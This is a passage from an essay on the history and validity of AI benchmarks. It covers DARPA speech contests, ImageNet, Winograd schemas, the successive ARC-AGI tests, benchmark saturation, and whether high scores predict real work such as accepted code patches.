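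His second reason is that researchers could test their own systems. Some had resented taking a test twice a year, and one said it was like being back in first grade, but they were soon running the tests every hour. His third reason is that a culture grew up around the contests, and belonging to it became so useful that many groups took part without funding.

The first reason complicates the case for the test-shortage view. If Liberman is right that DARPA could not have funded any other sort of programme, the test secured the funding, and a funder in 1985 would have been right to pay for one. But much of the later progress may then have come from having more people at work, and DARPA might have funded them just as readily with a less accurate test. The hourly self-testing is better evidence that the test helped researchers choose between changes, which is the benefit described in the selection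 model.

Nobody had measured error rates in a comparable way before 1987, so it is impossible to say how much faster progress became. Hidden Markov models also needed computing power and digital recordings that had been scarce until then. The contests do show fairly clearly that a shared test could settle an argument. Linguists and engineers had debated for years whether to use rules or statistics, and two rounds of scoring did more to settle the question than the debate had.

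### The Switchboard stall

In the early 1990s researchers began testing speech recognition systems on Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations. People on the telephone mumble, interrupt each other and leave sentences unfinished, and early systems got about 90% of the words wrong. The error rate fell to between 20% and 30%, stayed there for years, and then fell to about 10% after developers adopted deep neural networks, which have many layers of simple connected units.

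The task and the way researchers counted errors stayed the same throughout. The test was neither too hard nor too easy to measure progress, since a system that gets a quarter of the words wrong can do much better or much worse. So progress stalled despite a good test, and a better method restarted it, as the performance view predicts.

Reduced funding may be part of the explanation. Speech Technology's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research* notes that DARPA's funding for speech research declined in the late 1990s, and fewer people trying fewer ideas would slow progress under any test. But the funding did not stop as it had after Pierce's letter, and more money probably would not have had the same effect without a change of method.

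The test may also have prolonged the stall. A team that checks its score every hour will tend to keep changes that help immediately, and by 2000 researchers had spent more than a decade tuning hidden Markov models. A half-finished neural network would have looked worse by comparison, as Shieber's aerofoil would have. But large networks were very slow to train before researchers learned to use graphics processors, so a test that allowed for slower progress might not have brought them forward by much. When the networks did become good enough, everyone could see it from their Switchboard scores.

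### A million photographs

The common task method spread well beyond speech. Freiesleben and Zezulka attribute this to DARPA, which had the authority and money to make it the norm. It also became easy to take part. The 2021 textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* describes how the graduate student David Aha put a collection of datasets online for anyone to download, and how researchers came to rank learning algorithms by their results on the held-out part of a dataset.

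The most famous of these datasets is ImageNet, which appeared in 2009. Its makers took a list of nouns from WordNet, a dictionary organised as a hierarchy, and paid people online to label photographs. They ended up with more than 14 million images in over 20,000 categories. An annual contest began in 2010 with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. A system made five guesses for each test image, and the organisers counted an error if none of them was right. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives these winning results:

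| Year | Winner | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | A system without deep learning | 28.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

A trained person gets about 5% of the images in the ImageNet contest wrong. The organisers retired the image classification part of the contest after 2017, when it had little left to measure.

AlexNet, a deep neural network, beat the next-best entry in the 2012 ImageNet contest by about ten percentage points. The best older methods had improved by only about two points since the contest began, although the categories had changed slightly. The new test therefore produced only a small gain while methods stayed the same, though two years is a short trial. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers did not change the data after 2012, yet the winning error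 rate fell by more than half in the next two years. Better networks must account for most of that drop.

Results on a smaller dataset, of house numbers in Google's Street View photographs, support the same conclusion. The error rate fell from 36.7% in 2011 to 1.92% in 2015, but most of that fall is the difference between two methods that the dataset's makers tried in 2011. The 36.7% figure is for a weak method with hand-designed features. The other method, which learned its features from the images, already had an error rate of 9.4%.

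### What AlexNet owed to ImageNet

Koch and Peterson point out that AlexNet's design was nearly identical to that of LeNet, a network from 1989. AlexNet had some newer features, such as randomly switching off parts of the network during training so that it didn't rely too much on any of them. It was also much larger, with eight layers and 60 million parameters, compared with LeNet's three hidden layers and about 10,000 parameters. Its makers could train a network that large because they used graphics processors, which other researchers had shown a few years earlier to speed up this kind of training. They also had far more labelled images than anyone had in 1989.

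Nobody can divide the credit into percentages, because each ingredient depended on the others. A network of that size trained on only a few thousand images could have memorised them and learned little that applied to new pictures. Training it on the full set of images without graphics processors would have taken far too long.

ImageNet was both a test and a supply of training data, which matters for the dispute over tests. If its makers had released the 1.2 million labelled images without holding a contest, the AlexNet team could have built the same network and checked it on images they had set aside. But they would have lacked a result that sceptics had to take seriously. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls a lot of stigma around deep learning. He thinks the field might have taken many more years to accept it without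 striking results on a benchmark that everyone understood. Koch and Peterson's publication counts show that research on neural networks grew explosively from 2013.

Wilson's view is hard to check because the speech researchers were learning about deep networks at around the same time. But it suggests that the contest mainly helped by redirecting other people's effort once a good method existed. *Introduction to Computer Vision* makes the stronger claim that a shared competition drives progress and a large dataset alone does not. The history of ImageNet can't establish this, because the dataset and the contest appeared within about a year of each other.

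The network designs that did well in the ImageNet contest also seem to work well beyond its own photographs. *ImageNot* (2024) describes a dataset built to match ImageNet in size but otherwise be as different as possible, with noisy images and labels from the web. When the researchers trained the main networks of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the networks ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. But on some practical image datasets, a network with a better ImageNet score is not reliably better.

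The essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems adds that developers often tried designs first on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of things like frogs and trucks, then tested the promising designs on ImageNet. Networks that do better on one dataset usually do better on the other, so researchers could try many ideas with little computing power and still choose well. Few proposed tests of general intelligence would allow both.

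### Old algorithms and new datasets

The scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross suggested in 2016 that datasets might be what limits progress toward human-level AI. He was answering an annual question to scientists and writers, in Edge's *What Do You Consider the Most Interesting Recent [Scientific] News?* (2016). He took six well-publicised breakthroughs and worked out how old the main algorithm and the main dataset had been at the time:

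| Breakthrough | Age of algorithm (years) | Age of dataset (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet classifies images, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's system plays Atari games, 2015 | 23 | 2 |
| **Average** | **18** | **under 3** |

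He argued that if the algorithms had existed for 18 years and success came within three years of the right data becoming available, the missing ingredient was probably the data.

Six cases is a very small sample, and he chose them because they had succeeded. A fair sample would also include datasets that led to no breakthrough. The ages also depend on what counts as the algorithm. He dated GoogLeNet's algorithm to the first networks of its general type, but its own design was new in 2014, and DeepMind had first described its Atari method in 2013. Using those dates lowers the average age of the algorithms from 18 years to about 10. Datasets look young partly because people keep replacing them. Watson used a copy of Wikipedia from the year before, and any later system would also have used a recent copy.

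In most of these cases the computers were even newer, so the same reasoning could show that hardware had been the obstacle. One of the breakthroughs is also doubtful. Wissner-Gross says speech software reached human level on spontaneous speech in 1994, but the dataset he names consisted of people reading aloud from the *Wall Street Journal* and other texts. Systems of the early 1990s got most of the words wrong on real telephone conversations.

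Even if he was right, his comparison would mostly support paying for training data. Systems used Google's web pages and Deep Blue's 700,000 grandmaster games, but nobody ranked rival systems on them. Only the speech, image and Atari collections also served as shared tests.

He also predicted that the algorithms and hardware of 2016 might be enough for a machine to write long creative works, pass standard exams or even pass the Turing test within a few years, given the right datasets of writing, exam questions and conversation. He was right about the importance of data, but the existing algorithms and hardware were not enough. Machines did learn to do these things, but their developers relied on the Transformer, a network design from 2017, and on vastly more computing power. Most of the data was ordinary, unlabelled text from the internet.

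### Fast progress on a narrower front

Koch and Peterson think benchmarks sped up AI research and narrowed it. Before the 1980s, researchers had many theories of intelligence and no agreed way to compare them. Benchmarks let them compare methods by accuracy alone, without first agreeing on a theory. Newcomers could see what counted as an advance, and researchers could find out whether an idea had worked without years of peer review and debate.

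Koch and Peterson argue that shared tests also led researchers to stop exploring. If a scientist needs a record score to publish in a leading venue, the safest plan is to start from the method that holds the record and improve it slightly. For about twenty years this did not narrow the field much, because several kinds of method had similar accuracy and researchers still valued theory and simplicity. After 2012, deep learning was clearly more accurate than the alternatives, and its models improved with size. The amount of work on the alternatives stayed roughly the same while the field grew quickly. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop.

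Their evidence for the narrowing is stronger than their evidence for its cause. Researchers might have moved to deep learning anyway, because it worked. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* describes benchmarks and deep learning as reinforcing each other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, which suited deep learning, and deep networks were so hard to understand that researchers had little but accuracy to judge them by. That seems more plausible than the idea that benchmarks alone caused the narrowing.

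Critics also doubt how much the record scores meant. *Position* (2026), which argues that research should centre on ideas, cites findings that the winning model often depends on the choice of test set, and that chance differences between training runs can be larger than the reported gains. These problems matter most for small improvements, whereas AlexNet's ten-point lead was far too large to be luck.

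Koch and Peterson nevertheless conclude that benchmarks brought the field closer to general AI than free exploration had. They write that passing the Turing test took a market for artificial customer service agents, "not a theory of a mind". Shieber, who wanted prizes for basic science, had expected the opposite.

### From narrow tests to general methods

AlexNet could only sort photographs into a thousand categories, so its score was not evidence of general intelligence. But its developers' method of training a large network on a lot of data with graphics processors also worked for speech, translation and much else. Similarly, the Transformer's inventors at Google showed that it performed well on standard translation tests, and it later became the basis of language models that can attempt almost any task in text. A narrow test can therefore reveal a general method even when the winning system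 is narrow.

Shared tests don't always lead to methods that work on other problems. Chess led to Deep Blue, and the Message Understanding Conferences led to keyword spotting. The difference may be whether programmers can win by writing the rules themselves. ImageNet contestants had to tell a Blenheim spaniel from a Welsh springer in photographs taken from any angle. Nobody could write good enough rules for that, so programs that learned from examples won. This explanation rests on only a few cases, though, and people tend to remember the tests whose winners later proved important.

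Pierce was sure that a typewriter that transcribed ordinary speech would need something like a native speaker's intelligence, but software that couldn't hold a conversation eventually got about 90% of the words right on Switchboard. A test's designers can be just as wrong about which abilities it takes to pass.

Speech researchers also had an advantage over AGI researchers because people mostly agree on what a caller said. DARPA could choose transcription as the goal and fund everyone to pursue it, but choosing a goal and funding it could not have settled which tasks make up general intelligence or how to weight them.

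The move to benchmarks even displaced a measure that would have helped. Koch and Peterson note that early machine-learning papers often included a learning curve, a graph of how accurate a program became as it saw more training examples. Researchers who had to publish these curves had a reason to build programs that learned from little data, an ability close to what Chollet later wanted to measure. As leaderboards took over, tables of final accuracy largely replaced the curves.

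## Two tests built to resist shortcuts: Winograd schemas and ARC

A test of intelligence is worth little if programs can pass it by taking shortcuts, whereas it hardly matters how a program produces an accurate transcript of speech. Hector Levesque and François Chollet both thought good tests of intelligence were missing, and each designed one to resist shortcuts. Machines now do about as well as people on both tests, so we can check how long they took to reach that level, what sort of system did so, and whether those systems had the ability each designer wanted to measure.

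### The trophy and the suitcase

"The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Readers can tell at once that "it" means the trophy. If "large" is replaced with "small", "it" means the suitcase. In 2010 the AI researcher Levesque proposed testing machines on pairs of sentences like this instead of using the Turing test. He called them Winograd schemas, after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who helped Levesque develop the test, later co-wrote a history of it, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022).

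Programs could often guess what a pronoun referred to by using word associations. In "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", a program could pick the racecar just because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. Levesque's rules excluded sentences like that.

The use of pairs also protects the test against other tricks. The examiner picks one sentence from each pair at random. A clue that both sentences share, such as which noun comes last, points to the same answer for both, so it is right only half the time. To do better, a program has to use the word that changes. Levesque thought this would take common sense, such as knowing that things don't fit into containers smaller than themselves. In most studies, people get between 90% and 96% of such questions right.

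Good schemas are hard to write. Davis wrote about three an hour, and the standard set has only 273 sentences. Critics pointed out that if ten programs guess at random, the best of them has more than a one-in-three chance of scoring above 55%. Kocijan and colleagues reply that even 100 sentences are plenty to tell a score of 50% from one of 95%. Both points are correct. The standard error at a score of 60% is about 3 percentage points, so the test could show whether somebody had solved the problem, but it couldn't reliably show which of two changes to a program was better.

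### From guessing to 90%

The only Winograd schema contest took place in 2016. Six systems attempted a first round of 60 pronoun questions, and the best got 58% right. Most of the others contained only the knowledge needed for the organisers' published examples, so they did no better than chance on new questions.

A later experiment suggests that these programs lacked a reliable way to interpret the sentences and find the relevant facts. In 2019, Sharma built a reasoning program that solved 84.2% of the schemas when a person translated each sentence into logic and supplied the facts. When software did both, the program solved fewer than half.

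Language models took scores from little better than guessing to roughly human level within about two years. Kocijan and colleagues list these results on the 273 sentences:

| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Hand-written rules for finding relevant knowledge | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Language model trained for the task | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2, with no extra training | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT, with extra training on pronoun questions | 72.5% |
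| November 2019 | RoBERTa, with extra training on about 40,000 similar questions | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, with no extra training | 88.3% |

The test went unsolved for about nine years. The first system to reach 90% was RoBERTa, a general language model that researchers then trained on questions of the same kind. GPT-3 scored almost as high without that extra training. The schemas had been on the web for years, so GPT-3's training data may have included some of them with their answers. Even so, programs designed from scratch for the schemas had never scored much above 60% on the full set.

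### Right answers without common sense

In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter emailed Davis to warn that a contest would attract clever engineers who would use brute-force tricks to solve the schemas without solving the problem of understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, thought a smart graduate student with the right resources could do it, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the BERT system that scored 72.5%.

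Kocijan and colleagues conclude that the test met its aims of being easy for people and easy to mark, but not its third aim of adequately testing common sense. About 14% of the sentences broke Levesque's rule that word associations shouldn't give away the answer. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People repair roofs far more often than trees, so a program can choose the roof without understanding the accident.

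They also cite experiments by Elazar and colleagues, who blamed the high scores on lenient marking, leftover clues in the sentences, and answers that had leaked into the training data. The scores fell considerably when the experiments corrected for these problems. Other researchers found that even when models chose the right answer, they often could not pick out the right explanation for it.

Kocijan and colleagues say one of their mistakes was assuming that because people use common sense to work out what a pronoun means, machines must too. Pierce had made the same mistake about transcribing speech.

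But their verdict applies to the models of around 2020. They acknowledge that Elazar and colleagues studied models with extra training for the task, and that the criticism doesn't cover models like GPT-3. Developers later built far more capable systems by training larger models in much the same way. So a high score in 2020 may have been an early sign that the method would eventually produce common sense, even if the models with those scores had little.

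### A harder set that lasted two years

The Allen Institute for AI tried to fix the test with *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019). The researchers paid people online to write 77,000 questions, and gave each writer a random how-to article as a starting point to keep them from repeating the same kinds of sentence. Other workers checked the questions, and 53,000 passed.

The researchers then used a program to look for clues that people would miss. RoBERTa converted each question into a list of numbers, and 64 very simple classifiers tried to predict the answer from those numbers alone. If at least three-quarters of the predictions for a question were right, the question probably contained a giveaway, and the program could discard it. The program repeated this until few such questions remained. In one discarded question, William could climb only beginner walls while Jason climbed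 advanced ones, because "he" was very weak. A program can match "weak" with "beginner" without knowing anything about climbing.

This left 12,282 questions. People got 94% right and the best model 79.1%, but by 2021 a model had reached 91.3%. GPT-4 later scored 87.5% after seeing only a few examples, according to *WinoWhat* (2025).

Kocijan and colleagues found that the filtering had damaged the test's main safeguard, the pairing of sentences. It often removed only one sentence of a pair, which left more than half of the remaining questions without a partner, so a shortcut that ignored the key word could now work. Some questions were also badly written. In one, a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths because the tablecloths "were square".

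Extra training on questions from WinoGrande, the test meant to replace the original Winograd schemas, also raised RoBERTa's score on those schemas to 90.1%.

### Puzzles without words

Levesque wanted to test what a system knows about the world. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, so he wanted a test on which such knowledge would not help. His benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, dates from 2019.

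Each ARC task shows a few pairs of grids made of coloured squares, with one input and one output in each pair. The solver has to work out the rule that turns inputs into outputs, then apply it to a new input and get every square right. For instance, each output might contain only the largest shape from its input, flipped left to right. The tasks contain no words, and the rules depend only on simple ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. Each task has a different rule, and the organisers keep the scored tasks secret.

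Two people who tried the secret tasks scored 97% and 98%. Machines did much worse until ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) announced results for a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3:

| Date | System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | – |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – |
| 2024 | Best contest entry | 55.5% | – |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 samples per task | 75.7% | $26 |
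| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 samples per task | 87.5% | $4,560 |

The last 12 percentage points or so took about 170 times as much computation, and the cost per task was about 900 times the roughly $5 that ARC Prize had paid people. This was not very efficient, although under Chollet's definition efficiency depends on training experience, not dollars.

Chollet nevertheless called o3 a genuine breakthrough. He thought earlier language models stored a huge number of small programs and retrieved whichever one matched the prompt, which doesn't help when a task needs a new program. OpenAI had not explained how o3 worked, but he guessed that it could build a new program by searching through many possible chains of written reasoning while another model judged which ones looked promising.

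It is also unclear how much OpenAI prepared o3 for the test. The company had trained it on 75% of the public training tasks, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. ARC Prize later reported that the o3 OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the one it had tested.

The puzzles were less resistant to shortcuts than Chollet had hoped. Years before o3's result, simple programs that tried one combination of operations after another had solved up to half of them. By the time of that result, a large collection of contest programs that needed little computing power could together score 81%. But o3 still failed some tasks that people find very easy, and Chollet did not consider it AGI.

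### The second and third versions

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, with the same format but harder puzzles. The organisers tried each task on two to ten members of the public and kept only the tasks that at least two people solved. That year's contest drew 1,455 teams, and the best scored 24% at a cost of about $0.20 per task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

General models overtook the contest entries within months. According to ARC Prize's *Results* page, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2% in June 2026, fifteen months after the launch, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November. GPT-6.2 also scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

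ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, is a set of simple turn-based games with no instructions. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a player has to explore, discover the goal, work out how the game behaves and plan a series of moves. The program that won New Rules by searching through millions of moves could not use that method here, since it needs to know the rules before it can search. The test also scores systems on how many actions they use, which penalises trying everything. People can solve all the games. R&D World reports that the best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, and several others scored close to zero.

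One of the two causes of the low scores was the software connecting the models to the games. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the official software discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the company kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

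ARC Prize replied that it used one standard set-up so that comparisons would be fair. It now reports results for two. As ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains, the standard one carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep, while the other preserves its reasoning. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives several of the standard scores that the results page leaves out:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Reasoning preserved |
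|---|---|---|---|
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC-AGI-3 was beaten in less than six months if we count scores from the set-up that preserves reasoning, but it is still unbeaten on the standard scores. The set-up also changes the ranking, with Fable 5.2 leading under one and GPT-6.2 Astra under the other. People playing these games remember what they were just thinking, so the set-up that preserves reasoning seems the better comparison with people. The standard scores are still useful for measuring how well a model writes notes for itself.

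NVIDIA (2026) raised Opus 5's score on the public games from 30% to 100% by running it in an agent system NVIDIA built. This shows how much difference the surrounding software can make, although developers can study the public games in advance.

### Learning games or learning the genre?

There is good evidence that Astra solved the games in roughly the way the designers intended. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking what was happening. Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, while a system relying on trial and error would have needed far more.

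Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. Guanghan Ning, who runs a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games called Witness, tested Opus 5 on it. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

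Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, though his benchmark can't show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize answered that the results don't rule out broader gains in reasoning. A few games are not enough to settle this, and Ning tested Opus 5, not the later models with nearly perfect scores. His results show why keeping the test games secret may not be enough, since developers could still gain skill by training on thousands of similar games, as Chollet feared.

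ARC Prize itself says that a perfect score would not prove a system to be AGI, because the games are small and predictable.

### Did better tests bring better systems?

Researchers may have learned from these tests what AI systems were missing. It is also possible that most of the progress came only once general methods were good enough, and would have come without the tests.

Winograd schemas mostly fit the second reading. The test's supporters were right that programs lacked everyday knowledge, but the researchers who tried to supply it directly made little progress. The solution came from training models to predict text, a method that had many other uses.

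ARC-AGI-1 arguably did more to show what was missing. Chollet had argued that larger language models would not be enough, and the score rose by only five points from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. In 2024 ARC Prize ran a second leaderboard that allowed the largest models and about 1,000 times as much computing power as the main contest, but progress on the two was similar. So some months before o3 appeared, anyone who took the test seriously could see that developers needed a new method as well as more computing power.

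It is harder to show that the test led anyone to the new method. ARC Prize (2025) says that its benchmark pinpointed the arrival of reasoning systems, but a benchmark can detect a breakthrough without having caused it. Chollet himself noted that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had hinted in June 2023 that the company was researching similar ideas. OpenAI cared enough about ARC to train on its puzzles, but reasoning also made models better at mathematics and programming, so developers had other reasons to pursue it.

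The scores before o3 could also have misled people. Chollet thinks that solving new tasks requires both a store of knowledge and a way to recombine it, and that language models already had more than enough knowledge. If he is right, the work that produced GPT-4 supplied one of the two things o3 needed but barely raised the ARC score. Goertzel and Wigmore would have expected this pattern from a system with a missing component. A funder who judged language models by ARC in 2023 might have stopped funding them.

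Purpose-built systems and general ones are harder to separate in the later versions of ARC. Faisal reports that four contest teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in December 2026, and that Yi-Chia Chen's winning system scored 91.25%. Contest systems have to run offline on modest hardware, so these scores reflect a gain in efficiency. But at least one of the top entries depended on a general model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built around an open language model from the Qwen family, which scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's. For ARC-AGI-2, several copies of the model write and test programs separately, and another copy checks and revises their answers. Frieder credits many complementary choices, none of which was enough alone.

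Faisal also mentions a 76-million-parameter model, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2. A general model called Beam 1.0 scored 23.5%, though possibly on different tasks. A small special-purpose system can thus beat some general ones, so a middling score is weak evidence of general ability.

The clearest practical benefit may be the feedback. ARC Prize records every AI run on ARC-AGI-3 along with the model's written reasoning. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, it wrote out a winning strategy for each public game and had coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning to find where the models went wrong. Cohen wanted tests to give much the same kind of feedback.

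Chollet wrote in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can write tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. ARC Prize plans to launch a fourth version of ARC in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Most people don't find it easy to come up with new ideas, so the fourth version may have to give up the comparison with ordinary people that made the first three persuasive.

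## Whether high scores predict useful work

The performance view depends on existing tests being valid. Developers can use a low score on a valid test to decide what to work on, but a low score on a poor test may only lead them to work on the wrong things. Validity mattered less when machines failed at nearly everything. The best systems of late 2026 score high on many benchmarks, so it now matters a good deal whether they are equally good at the work those benchmarks are meant to represent.

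Humanity's Last Exam shows how fast scores have risen. In January 2025, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published this set of very hard questions from many academic fields. Phan and colleagues' paper on the test reported that the best model got 8% right. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2.

The comparison slightly favours the newer model, because it could use tools. The first scores were also low partly because the organisers had looked for questions that leading models got wrong. Scores still rose from near the minimum to nearly three-quarters in 22 months. But few jobs consist of answering exam questions, so the rise doesn't show how much more useful the models became.

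### When the top scores bunch together

Nearly half of the benchmarks that Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined could no longer separate the best models well. They studied 60 text benchmarks and gave each a saturation index:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, and SE is the standard error of the difference. An index near 1 means the top five are practically tied. The index was at least 0.7, which the researchers call high, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

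The "nearly half" figure is rough because it depends heavily on how they calculated the standard error. To keep huge benchmarks from dominating, they treated a benchmark with n questions as if it had only √n. Suppose the best model scores 90% on 1,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 87%. Their method gives an index of 0.87, which is high, but counting all 1,000 questions would give about 0.01, which is low. When they counted every question, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the order of the benchmarks changed little.

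Akhtar and colleagues also found that benchmarks with hidden test data were about as saturated as public ones. Only four of the 60 had hidden data, so this is weak evidence that hiding the data doesn't help, though it fits what happened to ARC's secret tasks. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, partly because more questions mean a smaller standard error in the formula.

*Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) argues that scoring often causes saturation, which researchers usually address by building a harder benchmark. Most benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps, record only whether each attempt passed or failed.

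Dong and colleagues' clearest example is ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests. By contest score, the top ten models fall into three groups that differ by more than chance. When the same attempts were scored by whether they beat the median human contestant, five models passed 39 of the 40 contests, and the top ten were statistically tied. Requiring a model to beat the contest winner split the top ten into two groups, but 89% of the models released before 2026 then failed every contest, because a pass mark separates only the models that perform near it.

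They propose giving credit on a continuous scale:

score = log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)

J is the quantity the task measures, such as running time. J_base is a weak baseline and J_ref is a strong human or expert result. Scores below 0 count as 0, and scores above 3 count as 3. Suppose the baseline program takes 80 seconds and an expert cuts that to 20. A system that cuts it to 5 seconds scores 2, but on a pass/fail test it would get the same result as the expert. In one real task, three models passed every time, but Claude Opus 5 achieved a median speed-up of 10.9 times and the other two only 1.3 times.

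This method works only on tasks that have something to measure. Dong and colleagues found none in a sample of 30 from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, and on some other benchmarks pass/fail scoring separated the top models well enough. Where the method does work, it takes little effort, as when Heineman and colleagues rescored a mathematics benchmark.

### What "reasoning" measures

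A benchmark that separates models may still measure the wrong thing. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% included a definition of what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% included any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

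One of their examples is AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model could do well on it and still struggle with larger numbers.

The review covers how researchers designed and described their benchmarks, so it can't show how misleading the scores are. A poorly described benchmark may still rank models correctly. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) examined the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If reasoning benchmarks measure reasoning, their scores should agree more with one another than with scores on knowledge benchmarks, but often they didn't. Scores on one social bias benchmark agreed more with those on the reasoning benchmarks than with those on the other bias benchmarks.

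This supports using a single measure of general ability, and it fits the correlations that Epoch AI found. But it also makes it harder for a team to know what to fix, because a low score for "reasoning" may not mean that reasoning is the problem. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) reports that five benchmarks are enough to predict a model's other scores with a typical error of about four points. Running only those five could save a lot of money, but the error is too large for choosing among the leaders on SWE-bench Verified, where the top ten agents are within 3.6 points of each other.

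### Trusting the order but not the score

In his essay on benchmarks for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt accepts most of the usual criticisms of them. But he thinks they worked for image recognition, where models kept their ranking on new datasets even though their scores changed. If rankings also carried over for language models, many problems with validity would matter less.

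Hardt doesn't think it holds, at least without a correction. Image-recognition researchers usually trained their models on the same data, but developers of language models use different data, some of which resembles the test. He compares the result to an exam for which a worse student has prepared better.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) tested whether benchmarks rank models more consistently when every model first gets the same extra training for each benchmark. It compared rankings of 61 models on 24 benchmarks, with and without that training. On average, two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time when the models were tested as released, and about 87% of the time after the extra training.

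So some of the disagreement came from unequal preparation. But the models were small, with fewer than 14 billion parameters, and most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice. Outsiders often can't retrain the leading commercial models this way. The method is also more useful to researchers, who may want to know which design would be better with equal preparation, than to customers, who have to use the model as it is.

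Rankings also seem more reliable than absolute scores when people or models grade longer pieces of work. *K-Bench* (2026) used three AI models to grade 1,602 attempts by nine systems at real requests from scientists. The three judges ranked the systems in nearly the same order, but two of them thought two systems had reached 8 on the grading scale, while the third thought none had. AI judges may agree partly because they share tastes, so even the rankings need checking against experts' judgments.

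*RehearsalBench* (2026) comes closer to comparing a benchmark with events outside it. It tests how well models predict what will happen when a company changes something. Its ranking of 12 models correlated 0.92 with how well they forecast the effects of real changes, and the same five models led both lists. That is encouraging, but the interval on the correlation is 0.50 to 0.92, and one statistical test couldn't rule out that the models were all equally good at forecasting the real changes.

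### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Test scores are easiest to compare with real work in software, because many projects publicly record which changes they accepted. SWE-bench Verified uses 500 problems from such projects. For each problem, a system writes a patch, or set of code changes, which must pass the project's automatic tests.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, asked whether the people who run those projects would accept the patches. It recruited four maintainers from three projects to review 296 patches by five models, without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so METR treated a 68% approval rate as a perfect score.

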